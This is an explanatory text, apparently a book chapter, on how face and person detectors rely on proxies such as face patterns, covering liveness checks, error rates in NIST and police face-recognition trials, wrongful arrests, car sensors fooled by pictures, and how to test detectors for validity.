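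Randomly changing the training images, known as *augmentation*, requires less knowledge of the shortcut. Stojnić and colleagues added colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey to a network's standard training. They also tried adding a single layer after training that makes JPEG settings harder to predict from the network's output. The last three columns give the interference from each type of trace, which is the percentage-point difference in accuracy between a test where the trace points to the right answer and one where it points to wrong answers.

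| Method | Accuracy | JPEG | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| More augmentation | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Extra layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The extra layer reduced interference from resizing and camera type, even though the researchers had trained it only on JPEG settings. They contrast this with an earlier study in which removing one shortcut made networks rely more on others. In this table, the combination lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, although the researchers say their methods do not reduce performance.

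The additional augmentation raised accuracy only modestly on unfamiliar kinds of image: from 44.2% to 45.0% on images with added noise, blur and similar damage, from 34.5% to 37.7% on art and other renditions of objects, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Traces of cameras and compression can therefore explain only a small part of the network's errors on sketches.

Gerigk and colleagues tried to stop robots from inferring the task from the viewpoint. They added a classifier that learns to recognize the task from the image part of the model, and trained the image part to make this difficult, so that the written instruction became a more reliable way to identify the task. They report that the method often eliminated the shortcut in simulation and on real robots. It suits their problem because the instruction always states the correct task.

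A face detector may not be able to tell people from posters using the image alone. Labelling posters as background in the training data helps only if printed faces differ in some way from real ones in the image. If they don't, the developer needs another measurement, such as the distance to several points on the face.

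## Checking that a detected face belongs to a person who is present

In November 2018 a public screen at a crossing in Ningbo, China, showed the face of Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the air-conditioner maker Gree Electric, with a caption saying that she had crossed on a red light. Dong was not at the crossing. According to Tech in Asia's *Businesswoman in China caught ‘jaywalking’ because her face was on a bus* (2018), the camera had recorded her portrait in an advertisement on the side of a passing bus.

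### From a bus advertisement to an offence

A system of this kind finds a face, matches it to an identity, and infers an offence from where the face was while the light was red. The first step succeeded because a clear portrait has the pattern of light and dark that face detectors respond to.

Accounts of the second step conflict. The screen gave the surname "Ju" for Dong's face. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* takes this as a sign that the system mistook her for someone else, while a report in the AI Incident Database treats it as a misspelling of the right name. A correct match would not have prevented the accusation, because matching establishes whose face a picture shows, and the advertisement did show Dong's. A more accurate matching program would have been more likely to accuse her of an offence she had not committed.

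The third step relied on a face on the crossing belonging to a person walking there. According to the Belgian broadcaster BRF, the bus was crossing lawfully. If it drove over the crossing the camera covered, pedestrians there had a red light at the time. Portraits on buses would then tend to appear while the system is recording offenders.

Ningbo's traffic police admitted the mistake on the social network Weibo on 21 November (Tang, 2018, Caixin Global) and deleted the record. Reports differ on what they did about the system. Li, in *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*, wrote that an upgrade was still to come. Identity Week's *Chinese state facial recognition wrongly shames businesswoman* quotes the police as saying they had already "completely upgraded the system to reduce the false recognition rate". BBC's *Chinese AI caught out by face in bus ad*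 (2018) describes the aim as telling advertisements from people, but doesn't explain how.

That June, the city had announced that its cameras at six intersections had caught more than 7,800 offenders. That figure counts the times the system flagged an offender, so it does not show how many of those flags were correct.

The system could ignore any face inside the outline of a vehicle. This would exclude bus advertisements and passengers, but it could also exclude a pedestrian walking in front of a bus, and it would not exclude a face on a poster behind the crossing.

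### What the checks measure

*Presentation attack detection*, also called liveness detection, checks that a face shown to a camera belongs to a live person rather than a print, screen or mask. The international standard for testing such checks, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines an attack by its goal of interfering with the system. The bus advertisement was therefore not an attack, but a camera would need the same kind of evidence to recognize it as a picture as it would to detect an attack.

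| Check | What the device measures | Why a print or screen usually differs | Who may fail it although present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Distance to many points on the face | It is flat | People far from the sensor, or with much of the face covered |
| Infrared reflectance | How much infrared light the surface reflects | Ink and glass reflect infrared differently from skin | People in direct sunlight, or wearing heavy make-up |
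| Skin texture | Fine detail in an ordinary image | Printing dots, screen pixels and copying change the detail | People in dim light, out of focus or on a poor video link |
| Motion and blinking | Changes between video frames | A print does not blink, and all its parts move together | People who cannot blink or who keep very still |
| Pulse | Slight changes in skin colour with each heartbeat | Paper has no blood flow | People with poor circulation or dark skin, especially in dim light |
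| Requested action | Whether the face moves as requested, at the right time | A print cannot respond | Blind people, and people with facial paralysis or a stiff neck |

For depth, a program can fit a flat surface to the measured points and calculate how far the points lie from it. A print fits closely even when someone tilts it, whereas the tip of a nose lies about two centimetres in front of the cheeks. Some devices measure such differences by comparing the views of two cameras. The depth error is then roughly

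error = z² × e / (f × B)

where z is the distance to the face, e the error in matching the two views, f the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the cameras. With a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 5 centimetres apart, the error is about 1 millimetre for a face half a metre away. At 10 metres it is 50 centimetres, which is more than the depth of a head. A phone can therefore use this check where a street camera of the same design cannot. John Honovich, replying to Miller (2018), in *Chinese Facial Recognition System Confuses Bus Ad For Jaywalker*, made a similar point about Ningbo, that liveness detection is "pretty hard to do" when a camera has to capture faces over a large area.

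Measuring infrared as well as red, green and blue can help distinguish a face from a printed photo, because skin and ink that match in those three colors can still reflect different shares of infrared light. But sunlight also contains infrared. If the device's lamp contributes 20 units to the reading and the sun contributes 200, a cloud that dims the sun by a tenth lowers the reading as much as switching off the lamp would.

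Texture checks depend on resolution. If a face 15 centimetres wide spans 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers 0.15 millimetres of skin. If it spans 100 pixels, each covers 1.5 millimetres, which is too coarse to show pores or most printing dots.

A check for spontaneous blinking takes time. If people blink at random moments, 15 times a minute on average, the chance that a person does not blink during a five-second recording is e^(−1.25), or 29%. It falls to 8% for ten seconds and below 1% for twenty. A check that uses a short recording therefore rejects many people who blink normally. A video played on a screen may also show blinks.

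The pulse signal is much weaker. If a heartbeat changes skin brightness by half a level on the usual 0–255 scale, noise of two levels per pixel hides it. Averaging 10,000 skin pixels reduces independent noise to 0.02 levels, which makes the pulse visible. Averaging does not remove the effects of a flickering lamp or a moving head. Melanin also weakens the signal by absorbing light before it reaches the blood.

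The app asks the user to make a randomly chosen movement and checks that the face makes it in time. With four possible movements and three successive requests, there are 64 sequences, so a recording made beforehand would contain the right one about 1.6% of the time. Users must understand the request and be able to carry it out.

### When the person at the bank cannot blink

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun went to a branch of ICICI Bank in India to open an account. NDTV's *How Acid Attack Survivor's KYC Struggle Led To Top Court's Landmark Verdict* reports that staff insisted she blink for the "live photograph" in the bank's digital identity check. She could not blink because of injuries from an acid attack. The check was meant to establish that a living customer was present, which the staff could see for themselves, but the procedure accepted only blinking, the proxy, as evidence.

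Prasun and other survivors took the case to India's Supreme Court, and Amar Jain, who is blind, filed a second petition. CourtBook's *Supreme Court Directs Inclusive eKYC Norms, Recognises Digital Access as Fundamental Right* lists blinking, head movements and selfies among the visual tasks that the petitioners objected to. The court ruled for them on 30 April 2025. Simte (2025), in *Access Denied?*, argues that the procedures' designers had not considered disabled users.

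Verdictum's *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible* reports that India's Supreme Court told the Reserve Bank of India to have banks offer alternatives to blinking as a test of liveness. The central bank amended its rules as of 14 August 2025, according to Chambers and Partners' *Employment 2025* (2025).

### Two error rates

The ISO/IEC standard defines a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the check accepts as genuine. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. The standard treats "attack" as the positive result, so a rejected user is a false positive. A developer checking for a living person would instead count an accepted attack as the false positive.

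Suppose, with invented counts, that a tester tries a check on 200 printed photos of faces and 1,000 genuine users. The check gives each attempt a score, and a higher score means stronger signs of an attack.

| Reject above a score of | Prints accepted | APCER | Genuine users rejected | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1% | 120 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5% | 40 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 20% | 10 | 1% |

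A bank that fears fraud might choose a threshold of 0.3, and an airport with long queues might choose 0.7. When attacks are rare, most rejections can be mistakes. If only 10 of 10,000 attempts use a printed photo, a threshold of 0.5 rejects nine or ten of those attempts and about 400 genuine users, so roughly 98% of the people rejected are genuine.

The standard calculates APCER separately for each type of attack and illustrates the reason with two systems. One detects nine out of ten types every time but always misses the tenth, so it detects 90% of attacks overall. The other detects 85% of attacks of every type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns of the tenth type can defeat it every time, so it is the better system only if nobody can use that type of attack.

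### NIST's test of software checks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 programs, from 45 developers, designed to detect attacks in ordinary pictures. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, report the results for about 21,000 genuine presentations and 20,000 attacks of nine types. They disclosed only the attack types that several developers' programs detected well. For attempts to pass as another person, the table gives the share of attacks missed in still pictures when each program's threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine presentations.

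| Type of attack | One program, from ID R&D | Best single program | Four programs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints and screens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flexible silicone masks | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 10% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 42% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 42% | 13% | 10% |

Four programs missed none of the 1,417 prints and screens, though their true miss rates could be as high as about 0.2%. The same ID R&D program, at the same threshold, missed 42% of two other types, so its perfect score on prints is weak evidence of how well it detects other attacks. Most competitors did worse than the table suggests, and the tenth-best program on type 1 missed 47%. To miss no more than 1% of type 4 attacks, the best program had to reject 20% of genuine pictures.

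Ngan and colleagues found that every program made more errors with prints and screens when less of the surrounding scene was in view, and some made many more. Those programs had apparently learned a shortcut and relied on the surroundings as well as on the surface of the face.

Video helped some programs but not others. To catch nearly all attacks, a program from Kasikorn Labs had to reject 19% of genuine still pictures but only 2% of genuine videos. A program from Kakao Brain missed 1% of attacks in stills and 4% in videos. There were only 79 attack videos, so one miss changes the rate by more than a percentage point.

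Ngan and colleagues also compared false rejections by race and sex, with each program's threshold set to reject about 3% of white men. Rates for the other groups varied from program to program, with no obvious overall trend. A buyer cannot conclude from the lack of a trend that a particular program treats all groups equally.

In a separate part of the test, on people who try to avoid recognition, NIST counted 1,209 pictures of people in ordinary protective face masks as attacks. Two programs from Rank One Computing flagged all of them. A developer who only wants to know whether someone is present would count each of those detections as an error.

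The test did not cover depth, infrared, flashing lights or requested actions, so its figures do not apply to devices that use them. Developers submitted the programs in early 2023, and current ones may be better.

### New cameras and new attacks

NIST chose attacks that were already public knowledge, so developers could have prepared for them. Error rates could be higher for an attack that no developer has seen. ISO/IEC warns against assuming that rates measured on one set of attacks apply to another, because no tester can assemble a representative sample of all possible attacks. For fingerprints alone, varying the known materials would produce tens of thousands of types of attack.

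The standard also says that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. For example, suppose genuine users' scores average 0 and prints' scores average 5, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer rejects everything above 2.33. A new camera then smooths or sharpens pictures differently, which shifts all the scores by one point.

| Camera | Genuine users rejected | Prints accepted |
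|---|---|---|
| The one used for testing | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Scores one point higher | 9.2% | 0.01% |
| Scores one point lower | 0.04% | 4.7% |

A team that tested the second camera only with prints would conclude that the check had improved. In practice, a new camera may affect genuine faces and prints differently, and then no change to the threshold restores the earlier rates for both.

Training can make the problem worse if a developer photographs most of the prints with one camera and most of the people with another, because the program may then learn to tell the cameras apart.

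### Does each check only add another proxy?

None of the six checks measures presence itself. A depth sensor responds to shape, which a statue also has. A pulse check responds to a rhythm in the colour of some pixels, and a blink check to a moving edge near the eyes. The claim that each check only adds another proxy is therefore correct, but a further proxy can still provide strong evidence. How strong depends on what else might be in front of the camera:

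odds after passing = odds before × (share of living people who pass / share of the alternative that passes)

If four in five of the faces a camera records belong to people and the rest are prints, the odds that a detected face belongs to a person are 4 to 1. If 95% of people and 5% of prints pass a depth check, passing it multiplies those odds by 19, to 76 to 1. If the rest are statues instead, and 95% of them also pass, the odds stay at 4 to 1. A developer therefore has to list the likely alternatives to a real person before deciding whether a check is worth adding.

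Requesting an action has an advantage over the passive checks because the app chooses the request only after the attempt has begun. Passing is evidence that something is responding at that moment, which a printed photo cannot do. It does not show that the something is a living face, or that the pictures came from the camera. Neither the ISO/IEC standard nor NIST's test covers attacks that insert false pictures after the sensor, which developers have to prevent by protecting the device and its connection.

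### Combining checks

If two checks each miss 5% of attacks, and their misses are independent, an attack passes both with a probability of

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

However, many misses have a shared cause. Suppose each check still misses 5% of attacks overall, but 2% of attacks defeat every check, perhaps because the light is poor, and the checks miss the remaining attacks independently. For the last column, suppose each check rejects 3% of genuine users, independently of the others, and a user must pass them all.

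| Number of checks | Attacks missed, independent | Attacks missed, shared cause | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 8.7% |

With the shared cause, the second check removes more than half of the misses. The third check removes almost none but still rejects more genuine users.

NIST's combination of four programs shows the same limit. On type 4 attacks, three of the four missed 13%, 19% and 42% on their own. If the programs' errors had been independent, at most 0.13 × 0.19 × 0.42, or about 1%, of the attacks would have escaped all four. The combination missed 10%. The comparison is rough, because Ngan and colleagues added up the programs' scores and kept false rejections at 1% in total, which is stricter than letting each program reject 1% separately. But all four programs examined the same pictures, so an attack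 that left few traces would have been hard for all of them to detect.

Checks based on different physical effects should share fewer causes of failure, but they may still share some. Many depth sensors use infrared light, so strong sun can disturb both the depth check and the infrared check. Blink and pulse checks may rely on the same compressed video. Attackers also make the checks more likely to fail together, because they look for an attack that passes all of them. A miss rate measured on attacks chosen by a tester may not apply to the attacks they find.

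Shared causes of failure affect genuine users differently. If the same 3% of them fail both checks, the total rejected stays at 3% instead of rising to the 5.9% expected from independent failures, but those people are rejected every time. Someone with severe facial injuries may be unable to blink or turn her head on request, so neither another attempt nor another check that depends on moving the face will help her. A member of staff who can see and speak to her has evidence of her presence that does not depend on these movements.

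## How reliable such detectors are in use, and how to test them

Suppose a face detector is used to tell whether people are on a pedestrian crossing. During the day, its camera records 950 people and 50 faces on bus advertisements, and the detector accepts all of them, so 950 of its 1,000 detections, or 95%, are correct. At night, 40 people cross and 50 advertisement faces pass. The detector again accepts all of them, but only 40 of its 90 detections, or 44%, are correct. The camera, program and threshold are unchanged, so a reliability figure describes a detector in a particular place and period.

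### People, posters and frames

The *base rate* is how common the target property is among the things a detector examines. If P people and Q printed faces come into view, and the detector accepts a share a of the people and a share b of the prints, its precision is

precision = aP / (aP + bQ)

P and Q depend on the site, while a and b depend mainly on the detector. Suppose a liveness check rejects nine in ten printed faces but no real people, which lowers b from 1 to 0.1. Precision rises to 99.5% by day but only to 89% at night. Light and camera angle can also change a and b. If darkness hides a fifth of the people from the detector, it misses eight of the 40 people there at night, and its nighttime precision drops to 86%.

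Combining the day and night results hides the difference. Without the liveness check, 990 of the 1,090 answers over the whole period (91%) are right, because most answers come from the daytime.

The unit of counting can matter even more. Suppose no buses run at night, but one poster hangs opposite the camera for eight hours. The detector processes ten images a second, and each of the 40 people stays in view for ten seconds. If each object is counted once, 40 of 41 detections are right, or 98%. If every image is counted, the people account for 4,000 detections and the poster for 288,000, so about 1.4% are right. Both figures are correct, but a security guard who receives an alarm for every image would find only the second useful.

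### One trial, several error rates

Police in Western Australia tested live face recognition in public places from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Cameras on or near marked vehicles recorded passing faces, and a program compared each one with pictures of people on a police list. If the similarity exceeded a threshold, officers received an alert and decided whether to approach the person. The target property was whether the passer-by was on the list.

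The table's totals for the whole trial come from Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The earlier counts come from Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* and Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as share of faces | Wrong, as share of alerts |
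|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | over 130,000 | 33 | 2 | about 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| First three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The police published wrong alerts as a share of faces scanned and took the low figure as a sign of high accuracy. By that measure, someone who is not on the list has about a 1 in 153,000 chance of a wrong alert at each scan. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which was about 1 in 32. The share of faces would look small for almost any system. Even if all 292 alerts had been wrong, it would have been only 0.02%.

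The fall from 6.1% to 3.1% is weak evidence of improvement. Two wrong alerts out of 33 are compatible with a true rate between 0.7% and 20%, and nine out of 292 with a rate between about 1.4% and 5.8%.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposes a third denominator, the 122 people arrested. According to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), he argues that the error rate will be known only after their cases have been heard in court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. But a court may acquit someone whom the program recognized correctly, so Rowlings's figure would measure whether the arrests led to convictions, which is a different target property from whether the program recognized the right person.

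His objection still shows that "correct" is ambiguous. The police report 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders whom officers identified and spoke to, and ten people located for welfare checks. About 97% of alerts were right if the purpose was to find people on the list, but at most 42% (122 of 292) were right if it was to find people to arrest.

The totals don't show how many people on the list walked past without an alert. A program that never raised an alert would have made no wrong ones. The police could estimate the misses by adding volunteers to the list and counting how often the cameras recognized them. Officers also decide which alerts were wrong, so if an officer made the same mistake as the program, the error would be counted as a correct alert. Commissioner Col Blanch said that none of the nine known errors led to an arrest.

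### The same program at another site

The trial also included three deployments at the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair. The cameras there scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, or one per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,200 elsewhere. People on the list were apparently rarer at the fair. If wrong alerts occurred at the trial's average rate per face, the fair would have produced about 1.5 of them, or 10% of its alerts, compared with 2.7% elsewhere. The police do not state how many of the 15 were wrong.

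A longer list also produces more false alerts, because each added picture is another chance of a false match. If those chances are small and independent, doubling the list doubles the false alerts. Reports of the list's size in the first week differ by a factor of two. Biometric Update put it at around 4,000 people, and AAP's *AI assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* put it at 8,000.

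Facial recognition has produced very different results in British police use. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police counted 2,554 incorrect alerts out of 2,632, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. By 2022 the number of incorrect alerts had fallen to zero. In London, University of Essex researchers observed six police trials in 2018 and 2019 and judged only eight of 42 matches correct, as Pacific Standard's *What Can We Learn From a Flawed Live Facial Recognition Experiment?* reports.

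Better software probably explains part of the improvement, but police have also raised their thresholds. London's early trials used 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and South Wales now uses 0.64. The UK's National Physical Laboratory found that a system used by the London police performed about equally well across demographic groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above, but not at lower ones. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy infers that the early trials would have worked worse for Black people than for White people, and criticizes the police for commissioning the research only after they had used the system many times.

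Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) cites these British tests to support the force's choice of NEC's NeoFace M40 program. The tests are relevant to the program, but they presumably included few Aboriginal Australians, some of whom have raised concerns about bias. Nine wrong alerts are also too few to compare groups.

A detector can also produce good field results and still have unresolved problems. Essex Police reported one wrong alert in 383,356 facial recognition scans, which Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* gives as 99.9997% accuracy. But the scans produced only 61 alerts, and one wrong alert in 61 is compatible with a true share of wrong alerts of almost 9%. The force later paused its deployments because of possible accuracy and bias risks, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of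 Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

### Similarity scores and a wrongful arrest

A similarity score measures how alike two pictures of faces are, as a proxy for identity. In December 2023 a sergeant in Jacksonville, Florida, told police in Jacksonville Beach that a search had found a "93% match on facial features" between a man in a restaurant's surveillance footage and Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 and held him overnight, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. These details come from ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which presents his side of a pending lawsuit, but CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* also reports that he was cleared.

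A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that two pictures show the same person. The database in Dillon's case held over 38.5 million images in 2022. If one in a million pictures of strangers scores 93% against a given photograph, a search returns about 38 strangers. Even if the culprit is also in the database and scores as high, each candidate has less than a 3% chance of being him, and if he isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong.

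A restaurant manager then picked Dillon out of six photographs. This added little evidence, because the program had selected him for his resemblance to the man in the footage, and the manager was judging the same resemblance. Records from number-plate cameras, which were independent evidence, showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the offence, but according to the complaint the investigator left them out of his warrant request.

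Even a correct match can lead police to the wrong person. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a sex offender who sent an undercover officer photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. The search found the man in the photographs, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested him. As with the bus advertisement in Ningbo, the system identified the face correctly, but that person had not committed the offense.

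Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports at least 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States since 2019. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of arrests that followed correct matches. Courts have begun to limit the practice. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let another man's lawsuit proceed and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

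### Pictures on the road

A driver-assistance system has far less time than a police officer to look for other evidence. In 2020 Ben Nassi and colleagues reported that a Tesla Model X slowed down for a projected image of a person, and that another commercial system, the Mobileye 630, mistook projected road signs for real ones. The Tesla also had radar, which would not have detected a solid object where the person appeared. The researchers supposed that the car's designers preferred that it react needlessly rather than miss a pedestrian.

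In March 2025 the engineer and video maker Mark Rober drove a newer Tesla, which used only cameras, toward a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Tesla drove through the wall, whereas a car with lidar stopped. The demonstration doesn't provide a failure rate, because it had few runs and used Tesla's Autopilot instead of its more advanced Full Self-Driving software. Drivers also rarely encounter such walls.

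Official investigations cover driving on ordinary roads, but they seldom establish which step in the chain failed. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving in October 2025 over possible traffic violations, including running red lights and driving in the wrong lane, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. A car that runs a red light may have failed to detect the lamp, misread its colour, assigned the signal to another lane, or braked too late.

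In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation that relates more closely to the sensors. It followed four crashes in which Teslas using the software had entered areas of poor visibility, from causes such as sun glare, fog or dust. One crash killed a pedestrian.

In the newest case, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It covers about 1,000 vehicles and four reported incidents, none with a crash or an injury. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, the cause could again lie in perception or in a later step, since a car has to recognize the sign and determine whether the lower limit applies at that moment.

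### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021. It argues for cameras partly on the grounds that people drive by sight and roads are built for human drivers. Cameras are also cheap, and a program can estimate depth from several views or from the car's own motion. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that radar and lidar reduce safety because the car has to choose between sensors when their readings conflict.

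Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar in its robotaxis on the grounds that different sensors fail under different conditions. Darkness and glare hardly affect radar, and lidar measures the distance to each surface, so a flat picture of a road gives different readings from an open road. But lidar loses range in heavy rain and fog, and conventional car radar has difficulty distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge or a sign.

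The answer to Musk's question depends on how harmful the errors are. Suppose camera and radar each miss 2% of obstacles and each raise one false alarm per 10,000 kilometres, and their errors are independent.

| The car brakes if | Obstacles missed | False alarms per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| the camera reports an obstacle | 2% | 1 |
| either sensor does | 0.04% | 2 |
| both sensors do | 4% | almost none |

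As with liveness checks, adding a second sensor under either of the two simple rules makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common. The Tesla in Nassi's experiment apparently followed something like the "either" rule, which is why its radar did not prevent the error. A program can do better than both rules by weighting each sensor according to its reliability in the current conditions, for instance by giving the camera less weight in fog. It can also respond to disagreement between the sensors by slowing the car gently while it collects more readings. Musk's point is therefore a weak argument against using more than one sensor, though it is a good argument against combining them badly.

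Extra sensors solve only some of these problems. Lidar can show that a painted road is a wall, but it helps much less with a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, because a real stop sign is also flat. To judge whether the sign applies to its lane, the car needs the sign's position and height, and perhaps a map. Lidar can also measure the distance to a school bus precisely without indicating that children may be getting off. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after one of its robotaxis drove around a stopped school bus, and the company issued a software recall that December.

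Comparing the crash rates of Tesla's and Waymo's fleets does not isolate the effect of their sensors, because the fleets also differ in their software, maps and roads, and in whether a human driver supervises.

### Testing a detector of people

A developer can find many of these failures before a detector goes into use by testing the proxy and the target property separately. The test begins with a written definition of the property. For a camera that controls an automatic gate, it might be "a living person has any part of their body inside the marked area at the moment of the answer". The definition has to settle doubtful cases in advance. Under this one, a driver inside a car counts, but the reflection in a window of someone standing outside the area does not. If testers decide such cases after seeing the results, they may unintentionally favour the detector.

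The developer then lists cases in which either the proxy or the property is present without the other. If a person detector responds to faces, the list includes people whose faces aren't visible, such as someone bending down, wearing a hood or walking away, and faces without a person, such as those on posters, phone screens and statues. Staff at the site can add cases that a developer would miss, such as a life-size cardboard figure that the marketing department puts out each December.

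Together with the two ordinary situations, this gives four groups of test cases. The counts below are invented, with 300 trials in each group. The last column gives the highest plausible true error rate. If the true rate were any higher, the test would produce this few errors less than 5% of the time.

| Situation | Correct answer | Errors in 300 trials | Error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
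| Person, face visible | yes | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| Person, no face visible | yes | 180 | 60% | 65% |
| Face, no person | no | 255 | 85% | 88% |
| Neither | no | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |

A test that included only the two ordinary situations would produce three errors in 600 trials, an accuracy of 99.5%. The other two rows show that the detector responds mainly to faces. Testing it on scrambled versions of the posters would show whether the face-like arrangement causes the false positives.

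The testers should report the four error rates separately. The average over all 1,200 trials is 36.5%, but that number depends on running the same number of trials in each group, and no real site has such a mixture.

### What zero errors can show

No errors in 300 trials does not mean an error rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives

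p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

which is about 1% for n = 300. This approximation is known as the rule of three. It also gives the number of trials a developer needs: to show that an error rate is below 0.1%, about 3,000 trials without a single error.

In November 2025 the UK Home Office tested live face recognition at the port of Holyhead in Wales and had no incorrect alerts among about 7,500 faces, as Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports. By the rule of three, the true rate of wrong alerts could be up to 0.04% of faces. That is below the trial's target of 0.1% but about 60 times the rate in Western Australia, so the result does not show that the two systems are equally accurate. There were only two interventions. If they came from the only two alerts, and both alerts were correct, the true share of alerts that are wrong could still be as high as 78%.

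The formula assumes independent trials. Three hundred pictures of one poster are closer to a single trial, since a detector that accepts the first will probably accept the rest. If testers take m pictures of each object and the correlation between results for the same object is r, then n pictures are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 30 people, ten pictures of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 pictures are worth about 55. No errors would then allow a true rate of about 5% instead of 1%. It is usually better to add people and posters than to add pictures of the same ones.

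### Repeating the test at each site

Anyone who counts how often each situation occurs at a new site can use the four error rates to make a first estimate of how often the detector will err there. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 events at each of two invented sites.

| | Staff entrance | Cinema foyer |
|---|---|---|
| Person, face visible | 800 | 400 |
| Person, no face visible | 150 | 50 |
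| Face, no person | 0 | 500 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 98 | 459 |
| Precision | 100% | 49% |
| Recall | 90% | 92% |

The estimate may be wrong because the error rates can change from site to site. A camera mounted higher captures more hair and less face, and a window behind the entrance puts faces in shadow every afternoon. The developer therefore has to repeat at least a smaller version of the test at each site during the hours when the detector will run, and again after a change of camera or software.

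Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) is a useful model for reporting sites separately. For each day and place, it lists the size of the police list, the number of faces seen, and the true and false alerts. On 12 December 2025 in Manchester city centre, there were 15 alerts from 40,766 faces. The police had confirmed 13 as true and listed the other two as "true" but unconfirmed. If both were wrong, the share of wrong alerts would be 13% instead of zero. At Pendleton Precinct the next day, there were no alerts from 1,824 faces. The register gives a false alert rate of 0, but a day without alerts provides no evidence about how often alerts are wrong.

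### Construct validity

Social scientists have long faced the same problem with questionnaires and test scores. A *construct* is a property that researchers cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, and *construct validity* is the extent to which a measurement captures the intended construct. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this idea to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argued that many harms arise from a mismatch between a construct and how a system measures it, for example when a court uses the risk of being arrested again to measure the risk of committing another crime.

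Validity is distinct from reliability, which here has a narrower sense than the everyday one and means that similar inputs give similar measurements. A detector that gives a positive result for the same poster in every image is reliable in this sense but not valid. Measurement stability, which is assessed by comparing models that the same training could have produced, does not prove validity either.

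Several of the aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe correspond to parts of the test.

| Aspect | Question about a person detector | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does it cover everyone who counts as present? | People without a visible face |
| Discriminant validity | Does it ignore things that only resemble a person? | Posters, screens and statues |
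| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of presence? | A pressure mat or a human observer |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people when someone acts on the answers? | Observation in use |

A person's presence is much easier to validate than socioeconomic status because a tester can walk to the gate and look. A developer who skips this check therefore has less of an excuse than a psychologist would. But the comparison with psychology is still useful because many systems go on to infer something nobody can observe directly, such as whether a pedestrian intends to cross or a driver is paying attention, and the labels used to test those inferences are themselves proxies.

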